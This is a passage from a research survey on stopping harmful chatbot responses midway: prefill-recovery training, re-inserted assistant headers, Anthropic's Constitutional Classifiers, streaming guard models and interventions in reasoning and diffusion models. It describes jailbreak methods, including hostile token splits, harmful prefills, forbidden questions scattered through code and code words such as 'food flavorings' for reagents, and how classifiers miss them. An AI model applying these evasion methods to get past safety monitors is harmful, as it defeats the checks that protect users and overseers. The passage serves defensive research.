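The comparison is too noisy to establish that matching all layers is the most robust option, though it looks that way. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the all-layer training with different random seeds, attack success on the most likely response ranged from 1.0% to 8.0%, a wider spread than the gap between matching one layer and matching all of them. Averaged over three runs, attack success was 2.0% when matching outputs and 3.8% when matching all layers, and the models refused 6.8% and 6.4% of the harmless requests, respectively. Every version worked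 on this model, and none clearly caused more over-refusal than another.

The choice of training prompts mattered more. When the researchers matched outputs on harmless prompts only, attack success was still 31.5%. When they used harmful prompts only, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

Matching activations at one token did as well as matching outputs along a whole response, and a probe for refusal at that token suggests why. On the untrained model, the probe recognised every harmful prompt with the standard split but only 31.7% of those with hostile splits. All-layer training raised the second figure to 98.4%. The hostile splits seem to prevent a refusal signal from forming at the last prompt token, and restoring the signal there is enough.

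Steering supported this explanation. Adding a refusal direction at layer 16, from the last prompt token onwards, made the model refuse 78.7% of 80 prompts with hostile splits that had previously produced unsafe answers. But it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. Training restored refusals more selectively because it also taught the model to keep answering harmless prompts as before.

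The versions differed more on two smaller models, and against an attack, not covered in training, that adds optimised text to the request. "All layers, prompt" matches activations only at the last prompt token, while "all layers, response" also matches them along the response. Attack success is measured on the most likely response.

| Model and training | Hostile splits | Added text | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score, change in points |
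|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no training | 32.0% | 41.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Outputs | 0.5% | 22.5% | 19.0% | −7.5 |
| All layers, prompt | 1.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% | −2.4 |
| All layers, response | 0.5% | 29.5% | 18.0% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no training | 38.5% | 46.5% | 7.0% | – |
| Outputs | 9.5% | 73.5% | 4.0% | −9.2 |
| All layers, prompt | 4.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | −54.1 |
| All layers, response | 9.5% | 76.0% | 4.0% | −7.7 |

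Matching all layers at the last prompt token was the only version that made all three models less vulnerable to both kinds of attack. The other two versions made Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to added text. Training against one attack can therefore weaken a model against another. The choice of token positions seems to matter at least as much as the choice between outputs and layers.

The method that appeared to work best also damaged capability the most, lowering Llama's MMLU score by 29 points and removing most of Gemma's ability in mathematics. This damage partly explains its low rate of successful attacks on Gemma. Of the responses to added text, 41% were broken, for example a single token repeated over and over, and Wolf and colleagues did not count these as successful attacks. Gemma's low refusal rate on harmless requests is also unreliable, because 29% of its answers to them were broken.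 Matching all layers along the response preserved capability better on both models, but it tripled Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests.

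## Checking for harm partway through a response

Training a model to recover from a harmful opening works less well as the opening gets longer. Developers can also check the response as the model writes it, without changing the weights. Such a check can run as easily at token 500 as at token 5, but it needs a signal that is still clear that late in the response, and the user may already have read the earlier tokens.

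### Restarting the assistant's turn

Before a chatbot receives a conversation, the surrounding software adds marker tokens that show where each turn begins and ends. The tokens between the user's message and the response form the assistant header. They typically include a marker that closes the user's turn, another that opens a new turn, and the word "assistant".

*Any-Depth Alignment* (ADA) inserts this header again in the middle of the response. Suppose the chatbot has written 100 tokens of the recruitment leaflet. ADA makes a temporary copy of the generation at that point and adds the header to the copy, so the model processes the request, the partial leaflet and then the start of a new assistant turn. In the "rethinking" version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, ADA shows the refusal to the user and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards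 the copy and the original response continues unchanged. The "linear probe" version generates no text. It classifies the activation at one header token, in one middle layer, as harmful or harmless.

Rethinking needs no training or access to activations, so the researchers could test it on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface. They added an assistant turn containing only the word "assistant". With long harmful prefills, Claude's refusal rate fell to 15% or less, and rethinking raised it to at least 90% at every prefill length up to 2,500 tokens.

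### Why the header carries the signal

In ordinary safety training, a refusal comes straight after the header. The model therefore learns to gather evidence for or against refusing at the header tokens, and it seems to do the same when they appear later. At the original header, the model has only the request to go on, which an attacker may have disguised. When the header appears again after 100 tokens of the leaflet, its attention can draw on that text too.

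The last generated token is a worse place to check for harm than the header. Its activation mostly predicts the next word, so it varies with whether the token is "the" or "join". The header is the same in every response, so any difference in its activation must come from the text before it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not separate it from the effect of refusal training.

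To compare probes on the header with probes on the last generated token, the researchers cut responses to 500 tokens, recorded activations every 25 tokens and trained probes on 600,000 examples. Header probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples in every model family tested. Probes on the last generated token were less accurate at every layer. In a two-dimensional map of activations from Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless responses overlapped directly after the prompt. As the responses grew longer, the header activations separated into two groups, while the activations of the last generated token became more mixed.

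Gemma 2's internal activations fit this account. Features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful response and became much more active at the inserted header. That result comes from one prompt, and the tool that identified the features was built for Gemma's base model, not the chat model.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, also found that the safety decisions of many chat models depend heavily on information gathered at these template tokens. They consider this a weakness that jailbreaks exploit, and suggest making models less dependent on the template. ADA relies on this dependence, so an inserted header might become less informative if developers followed their advice.

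The header may also reflect the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. Still, header activations can reveal harm that the model does not act on. On a DeepSeek model with weak safety training, the probe flagged nearly all harmful responses, although rethinking often failed to produce a refusal.

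### Five hundred tokens of harmful text

In the main test, the researchers placed the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer in the response and checked whether each safeguard stopped the response there. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the lowest result across four such collections. The last two columns cover harmless requests from XSTest and the MMLU knowledge test. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

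| Safeguard | Harmful text stopped, AdvBench | Lowest of four collections | XSTest requests refused | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Training for recovery | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Self-check prompt | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| ADA, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
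| ADA, linear probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The self-check prompt asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. It stopped more harmful text than rethinking did, but it also flagged three times as many harmless XSTest requests. According to the paper, the refusal figures for the safeguards count only the refusals each one added. Gemma with the linear probe would therefore still refuse the 14.0% of XSTest requests that the model refuses on its own.

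The probe's perfect score probably overstates how well it detects harm. The harmful text in this test came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer any request. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful examples in the probe's training data came from the same model, while the harmless ones came from two other collections. The probe may partly have learned to recognise the writing style of that model, whose answers often begin with phrases such as "Absolutely, here is".

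Attacks that change only the prompt are a better test, because each model then writes the harmful text itself. The researchers ran four well-known attack methods on 50 AdvBench requests and checked the response every 25 tokens. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Model | No safeguard | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
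| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe did well here too, so it must detect something beyond the style of one model. Rethinking was much weaker on models that are easy to jailbreak, since it depends on how readily they refuse. Granite Guardian let slightly fewer attacks through than the probe on four of the five models, but raised more false alarms. These attacks search for prompts that make a chat model comply and do not try to fool the probe, so an attacker who knew about the probe might do better.

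An attack also counted as stopped if any check flagged it, however late. A response that the probe flagged at token 400 appears in the table as stopped, even if the user had read everything up to that point.

The signal in the header survives further training better than the refusals do. When the researchers trained Gemma on harmless instructions, 50 steps cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate on harmful openings of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. After 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of those openings. Even after Gemma was trained on harmful answers, the probe stopped about 90%.

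### What each check costs

The model has already stored its attention keys and values for the earlier text, so a probe check takes about as long as generating one more token. The paper reports that each check takes 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory, regardless of response length. A check every 25 tokens therefore adds about 4% to the generation time. Rethinking can add up to 20 tokens per check, which increases generation time by up to 80% with a check every 25 tokens, or up to 20% with a check every 100.

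A separate classifier that reads a 10,000-token response from the beginning takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes. If it rereads the whole text after every 32 tokens, it processes about 1,400 tokens for the 260-token leaflet, but 1.57 million for a 10,000-token response, or 157 times its length. The streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) avoids rereading by processing each token once and keeping its earlier computation, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

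### Judging the request and the response together

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a constitution, which is a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the request and another for the response. At every token, the response classifier predicts whether the complete response will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

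Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, for chemical weapons only, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

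In a sample of the attackers' prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% after Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The input classifier thus stopped most of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this arrangement. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code and tell the model to reassemble and answer it. An attacker can also have the model use code words. For example, a request could define "gardeners" as fighters and then ask for a leaflet inviting people to join a gardening club. The leaflet would look like a gardening invitation to a classifier that checks only the response. In Anthropic's tests, attackers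 had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

Such tricks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap suggests that an attacker could find other versions that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then each new batch of response tokens in the context of the whole conversation. A question split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and a code is easier to spot when the classifier can also see its definition.

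The table compares the tested systems, starting with a version of the 2025 design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
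| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design, but the counts are too small to establish much on their own. At the older rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. But the questions and rewards changed between tests, which also affects how many vulnerabilities people find.

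### A cheap first screen

The third system saves money by running the large classifier only on the traffic that the small one flags, which is about 10% of the total. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but does not lead to a refusal, so developers can make the small classifier very sensitive. Part of the saving also comes from the large classifier being a newer version that cost a third as much to run.

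The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training such a probe raises a problem that affects every check on unfinished text. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at each token. Suppose a harmful and a harmless response share their first 50 tokens. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared part, although that part is harmless. The researchers avoided this by weighting the training loss at each token t according to the probe's score there, averaged over the last 16 tokens:

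weight at t = exp(score at t) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If a response had only two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, the first would receive 0.1% of the weight and the second 99.9%. The probe can therefore score the harmless beginning of a harmful response as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless response gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm can end the response. Averaging the scores keeps one unusual token from raising an alarm.

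On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, and a combination worked better than either. In the final system the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which computes

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

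Paid volunteers are not the most capable attackers, though. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. These probes check only the user's input, but one of their weaknesses also matters for long responses. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, partly because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If 10 tokens in 10,000 score 8 and the rest score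 −1, the average is −0.99, while the maximum is 8. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average reduced this problem but did not help much against attackers who adapted to the probe.

### Judging unfinished text

Checking a partial response for harm is harder than checking a complete one. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that classifiers trained on complete responses do worse on incomplete ones. For example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SentGuard* that WildGuard, a widely used classifier, had an F1 score of 95.4% on the complete responses in their own test set. When it checked the same set after each sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, partly because each additional check was another chance for a false positive.

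Some harm also takes time to appear. The same test set includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and many of the unsafe responses begin harmlessly. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught 26% of these responses after one sentence, 37% after two, 76% after four and 91% after six. Yu and colleagues trained their own classifier, SentGuard, on partial responses, with extra examples from around the point where harm begins. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. These sets contain many borderline cases, so the 7.41% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

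Another approach is to predict harm before it appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a classifier called StreamGuard to estimate

risk of a partial response = average harm score of its possible continuations

To get training targets for StreamGuard, researchers cut responses at many points, had four language models write four continuations each, and averaged a safety classifier's scores for them. This resembles the experiments in which Li, Karan and Chen cut a response and regenerated the rest, so a sharp rise in the risk score should mark a critical window. Of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and 2.5% later, and it missed 4.9%. However, in 91% of these responses the very first sentence was unsafe, so the test contains few responses that turn harmful late.

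Predicting harm allows earlier intervention but stops some responses that would have been harmless. Suppose 60% of the likely continuations of an essay on extremist recruitment are harmful and the threshold is 50%. The classifier then blocks the essay even when a historian is asking and the response would have been among the harmless 40%. Anthropic's probe has the opposite tendency, because its training lets it treat a response as harmless until harmful content appears.

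### What the user has already read

If a chatbot displays each token as soon as the model produces it, a later check can prevent only the harm from text not yet shown. If checks run every 100 tokens, up to 100 tokens of harmful text, more than a third of the leaflet, can appear before the next check. The *Qwen3Guard* report says that, in harder cases, its streaming classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time. By token 128, a user could have read nearly half the leaflet, which may be enough to recruit someone.

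A software error during Anthropic's first red-teaming programme showed how much a short delay in stopping a response can matter. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had flagged the responses, but the error had let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

Developers can avoid this exposure by holding text back until a check has cleared it. SentGuard does this one sentence at a time. The model writes each sentence while the classifier checks the one before it, so the main delay comes at the start. At 25 milliseconds per token, holding back 25 tokens adds about 0.6 seconds before the first words appear, and holding back 100 adds 2.5 seconds.

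Even when the system holds text back, the user keeps what earlier checks approved. This matters little if the first paragraph of the leaflet is a harmless introduction, but it is a bigger problem when an attacker splits a forbidden answer into pieces that each look harmless. By the time a check can detect the forbidden answer, the attacker already has most of it.

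## Intervening in the reasoning that precedes an answer

A reasoning model writes a long working text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for the recruitment leaflet, it might first write several hundred tokens about what the user wants and how to respond. A marker then closes the reasoning, and the leaflet or a refusal follows. An ordinary chatbot usually commits to complying or refusing in the first words of its answer, but a reasoning model can do so at any point in its reasoning. A safeguard can therefore act at the end of the prompt, at the start of the reasoning, at a sentence partway through, or at the switch to the answer. Repeated checks during a response can also cover the reasoning. If users can see the reasoning, it has to be safe too, because a model could draft the leaflet there and then refuse in its answer.

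### How early the outcome becomes fixed

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%. The first word alone predicted almost nothing, so the signal was in the activations, where it became readable near the end of the prompt.

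They also cut the reasoning at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among them,

variation = 4q(1 − q)

The measure is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. A value of 0.2 means that about 95% of the answers generated from a given cut agree, and the average was already below that after 20% of the reasoning. Later text often seemed to show a change of mind, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

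The reasoning can still matter for borderline requests. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. The researchers then selected prompts for which the chain determined the outcome, and regenerated the rest of the response after each sentence.

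In R1-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason from examples written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied or refused. For one harmful request, the model refused in all 15 attempts when that sentence described the request as something a user was asking. When a similar opening treated the request as the model's own question, responses scored 0.98 for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The best time to intervene may therefore depend on how a model learned to reason.

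### Adding a sentence at the start, middle or end

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests the simplest intervention, inserting a sentence such as "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" into the reasoning. Without it, R1-Qwen-32B, another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning raised the refusal rate by over 40 percentage points.

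When the prompt also contained a safety reminder, the model refused about 70% of unsafe requests with the sentence at the start of its reasoning, but only about 50% with it in the middle or at the end. The paper suggests that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has followed one path. The wording was the same in all three places, so the comparison isolates position well. However, a general statement about being respectful may work better at the start than at the end, when the model may already have a plan for the leaflet and need a specific objection to it.

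Later methods have tried intervening both early and later in the reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes SafeThink, which corrects only early reasoning steps, with little change in accuracy on visual mathematics problems. SafeRemind, from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), inserts reminders during the reasoning and uses the model's uncertainty to time them. It improved safety across five models and six benchmarks without harming reasoning, which suggests that later reminders can also work if well timed.

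### One edit in the first few tokens

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, edited the model's activations once, early in the reasoning, and then let it write without further steering:

h′ = h + g · α · δ

Here δ is a safety direction and α is the strength. The gate g is 1 if a linear classifier labels the request harmful and 0 otherwise. δ was found by comparing activations from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, then adjusted to make safe continuations more probable and unsafe ones less probable.

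On R1-Llama-8B, an edit at layer 20 and the third reasoning token raised the share of outputs with both safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29.1% to 82.1% on 273 harmful requests. An edit at the end of the prompt reached 71.3%, but its direction had a different starting point in training, so position may not explain the whole gap.

Their test of position shows that a poor direction can easily be mistaken for a poor position. They trained a separate direction for each of the first five reasoning tokens. The fourth token's direction barely helped, although a probe could detect risk better there than at the third token. When they used the third token's direction at the fourth token, it worked well. They then applied that direction, at the same strength, to each of the first nine tokens. The gains were much larger at the second to sixth tokens than at the seventh to ninth. The best position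 also moved when they put neutral text at the start of the reasoning, so it depends on context rather than a fixed token count.

The activation edit improved safety almost entirely by changing the next token. Replacing only that token with the one the edited model would have written produced about 98% of the safety gain, while editing the activation but keeping the original next token produced almost none.

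*First Token Matters* (2026) also locates the loss of safety at the first reasoning token. It finds that short safety phrases placed there can work better than longer ones. The paper replaces the phrase with a single learned vector, because the available vocabulary limits what a phrase can do.

### The sentence after the model restates the request

Reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the next sentence the key sentence, because it tends to show whether the response will be safe. "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a refusal, while a sentence that starts planning the answer usually leads to compliance. The paper reports an informative key sentence in 87% of 30 responses from R1-Llama-8B, and in all 30 from a copy with ordinary safety training.

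The restatement can expose a request that an attacker has disguised. The researchers collected 148 restatements from jailbreaks that had succeeded against the safety-trained copy, then asked the same model to judge each request from its restatement alone. The model recognised 80% as unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so it does not measure how often the model would wrongly flag one.

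SafeKey is a training method that tries to make the model use this information in the key sentence:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.2 · safety prediction loss + 0.2 · hidden request loss

Two small classifiers use the model's activations to predict whether the request is safe. One uses the request and the restatement, and the other uses only the restatement. Developers discard the classifiers after training, but the model keeps the changes that made its activations easier to classify. The last term trains the model to write the key sentence from its restatement, with the request hidden.

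The table shows the share of responses from R1-Llama-8B that received the highest harmfulness score.

| Test | No added safety training | Ordinary safety training | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message jailbreaks | 72.8% | 27.6% | 18.0% |
| Jailbreaks over several messages | 42.7% | 48.3% | 39.9% |
| Harmful opening of 20 tokens | 70.2% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| Average over six tests | 49.5% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

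Most of the improvement came from the safety prediction, which lowered the average to 16.7% on its own. Predicting safety from the whole response worked less well, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that early signals matter more. But a whole response includes the refusal, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the refusal, without the model learning to recognise risk any earlier.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moves the training signal even earlier, to activations before the reasoning starts. It also reports fewer successful attacks and no loss of reasoning ability.

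### Refusals lost at the switch to the answer

A model can recognise a harmful request throughout its reasoning and still comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate the probability of a refusal at every token. In poorly aligned models, this probability rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

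The high score may partly reflect the topic, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. It could have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of an intention to refuse. A further experiment gives better evidence that something suppresses the refusal. The researchers identified attention heads that lowered the score at the closing tokens, and when they switched off about 3% of the heads, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded. The model also refused more often when they cut its reasoning short and forced an immediate answer.

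They then used the drop to choose training examples:

misalignment = highest refusal score during reasoning − final refusal score

Training R1-Llama-8B on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced it to 2.5%. The benchmark results don't include a model trained on 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much choosing the examples with the largest drops helped.

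Steering only the final answer may be less effective when the reasoning before it is left unchanged. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in one model that a fixed chain of thought weakens steering along a direction taken from template tokens.

The late drop is consistent with the finding that outcomes are mostly fixed after 20% of the reasoning. A model that reliably abandons its refusal at the end will comply from almost every cut, so its answers will vary little. But the drop does mean that recognising harm early is not enough, because the model's reasoning must also lead to a refusal. The edit by Zhang and colleagues often achieved this in R1-Llama-8B, one of the models that Yin and colleagues chose to repair. Acting at the start can therefore be enough for many direct requests, but 18% of outputs were still unsafe after the edit, and the requests were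 not designed to defeat it.

### Opening cues in base models

The first words of a model's output can influence whether it refuses a request, even without safety training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by giving the base version of Olmo 3 7B different openings to continue for XSTest's 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones.

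| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay" after a paragraph break | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |

When the supplied opening was an apology, the model refused almost everything, including a question about stopping a Python process. The classifier that counted refusals was also given this opening, so the apology may have inflated the count slightly. When the opening was a paragraph break followed by "Okay", the model reasoned about the request first and refused much more selectively.

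The difference between the two forms of "Okay" suggests that the effect comes from patterns in the training data rather than the word's meaning. In part of Olmo's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation for mathematics by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retraining the model. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They did not run the same test for refusal.

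Where the text was inserted also affected accuracy in mathematics. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

Among the models tested, only Olmo showed the selective effect, so a developer could not simply copy the opening to another model. In two Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a paragraph break reduced refusals of unsafe requests.

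### Needless refusals

Ri and colleagues tested three defences that act during generation and six that retrain the model. The first three either had little effect or reduced successful attacks but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Retraining changed behaviour more, but again mostly by making the model refuse too much. Switching reasoning on made none of the four models both safer and less prone to needless refusals.

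The wording of an inserted sentence can affect how often a model answers harmless requests more than the sentence's position does. In the test with a safety reminder in the prompt, R1-Qwen-32B answered about 96% of harmless XSTest requests with the sentence at the start of the reasoning and 98% with it later. Placing the sentence at the start rather than later also raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 20 points. A longer, more explicit warning at the start raised those refusals by about 10 points more, but reduced answers to harmless requests by over 10 points.

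The next table gives the rates for the other interventions on R1-Llama-8B. The harmless requests in XSTest look dangerous, so they are not comparable to the other kind of harmless request.

| Intervention | Harmless requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at the third reasoning token | Ordinary instructions | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Same edit, with the gate | Ordinary instructions | 5.3% | 5.4% |
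| Ordinary safety training | XSTest | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| SafeKey | XSTest | 3.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests with SafeKey came from the safety training it builds on. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few borderline cases, which more varied examples might correct. After repairing the switch from reasoning to answer, Yin and colleagues measured the model's knowledge and reasoning, but not how often it refused harmless requests.

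The gate removed nearly all the needless refusals that the single edit had caused, without reducing safety on the 273 harmful requests. But its developers trained it to separate direct harmful requests from harmless ones, and everyday instructions are easy to recognise as harmless. A historian's question about how terrorist groups recruit would be a harder test, because it shares most of its vocabulary with the request for the leaflet.

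## Text diffusion models, where step and position come apart

A chatbot that writes from left to right always writes the opening of a response first, so experiments on such models cannot show whether the opening matters because the model writes it early or because it comes at the start of the text. Masked diffusion models let researchers test the two explanations separately.

A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA fills in a fully masked response over several steps. Commitment is the step at which a masked position receives its final token, and the usual procedure commits the most probable predictions first. Suppose the model has six positions for its reply to the request for a recruitment leaflet:

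| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| After step 1 | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | leaflet |
| After step 2 | □ | □ | can't | □ | □ | leaflet |
| After step 3 | Sorry | I | can't | write | that | leaflet |

The model first commits the last word, "leaflet", because that word is likely whether the model complies or refuses. At that point the reply could still become "Sure, I can write that leaflet". In the second step, the model commits "can't" in the middle, which rules out that reply, and the opening word then has to fit a refusal.

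Attention runs in both directions, so "can't" influences the words before and after it. For the same reason, tokens before the user's request can carry information about it, as Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) note in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

In practice the order is less free than this example suggests. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had the chat version of LLaDA write 128-token responses in 32 steps. The average position of newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with each step, for both harmful and harmless prompts. Dream and MMaDA, two other text diffusion models, also tended to write from left to right. To separate step from position, researchers therefore have to fix a token in place out of order rather than only observe the model.

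### A refusal fixed at the outset

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang and colleagues placed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." in a 128-token response to a harmful request, then let the model fill in the rest. They varied the sentence's position but always inserted it before the first denoising step. The table gives attack success rates for the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, which have had no safety training.

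| Place of the refusal | LLaDA-Base | Dream-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| Front of the response | 7.67% | 10.86% |
| One eighth of the way along | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| One quarter | 35.14% | 35.78% |
| Halfway | 35.46% | 48.56% |
| Three quarters | 41.85% | 60.38% |

Position still matters a great deal, and a refusal works best at the front in both models. Placed three quarters of the way through the text, it kept more than half of its effect on LLaDA-Base but only about a tenth on Dream-Base. Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens fixed early in generation affect safety wherever they appear in the text, which fits LLaDA better than Dream. A phrase that signals compliance has the opposite effect on models with safety training, and is also strongest at the front.

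The responses show how a late refusal can change the text before it. In one about starting a cult, the base model introduced the fixed sentence with "Here's a possible response from the chatbot:" and then explained why cults are wrong. In another, the model began with a passage about gathering loyal followers but ended it with a question about recruitment that the fixed sentence could answer.

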